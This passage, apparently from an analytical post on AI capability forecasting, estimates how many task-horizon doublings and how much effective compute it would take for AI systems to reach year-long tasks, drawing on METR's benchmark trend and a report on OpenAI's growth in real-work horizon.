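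A lower starting point of 16 minutes wouldn't by itself show that the long-horizon run is needed. Going from 16 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. Since 10^38 FLOP is about nine orders of magnitude more than 7 × 10^28, each doubling could take up to five times as much effective compute as the one before, and the total would stay below 10^38. On METR's benchmark, each doubling has taken only 2.2 times as much.

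The rate of improvement on real work matters more. If the horizon on real work takes longer than about eight or nine months to double while effective compute grows tenfold a year, the trend reaches year-long tasks only after 10^38 FLOP. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. But that is only a few months of data from one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.
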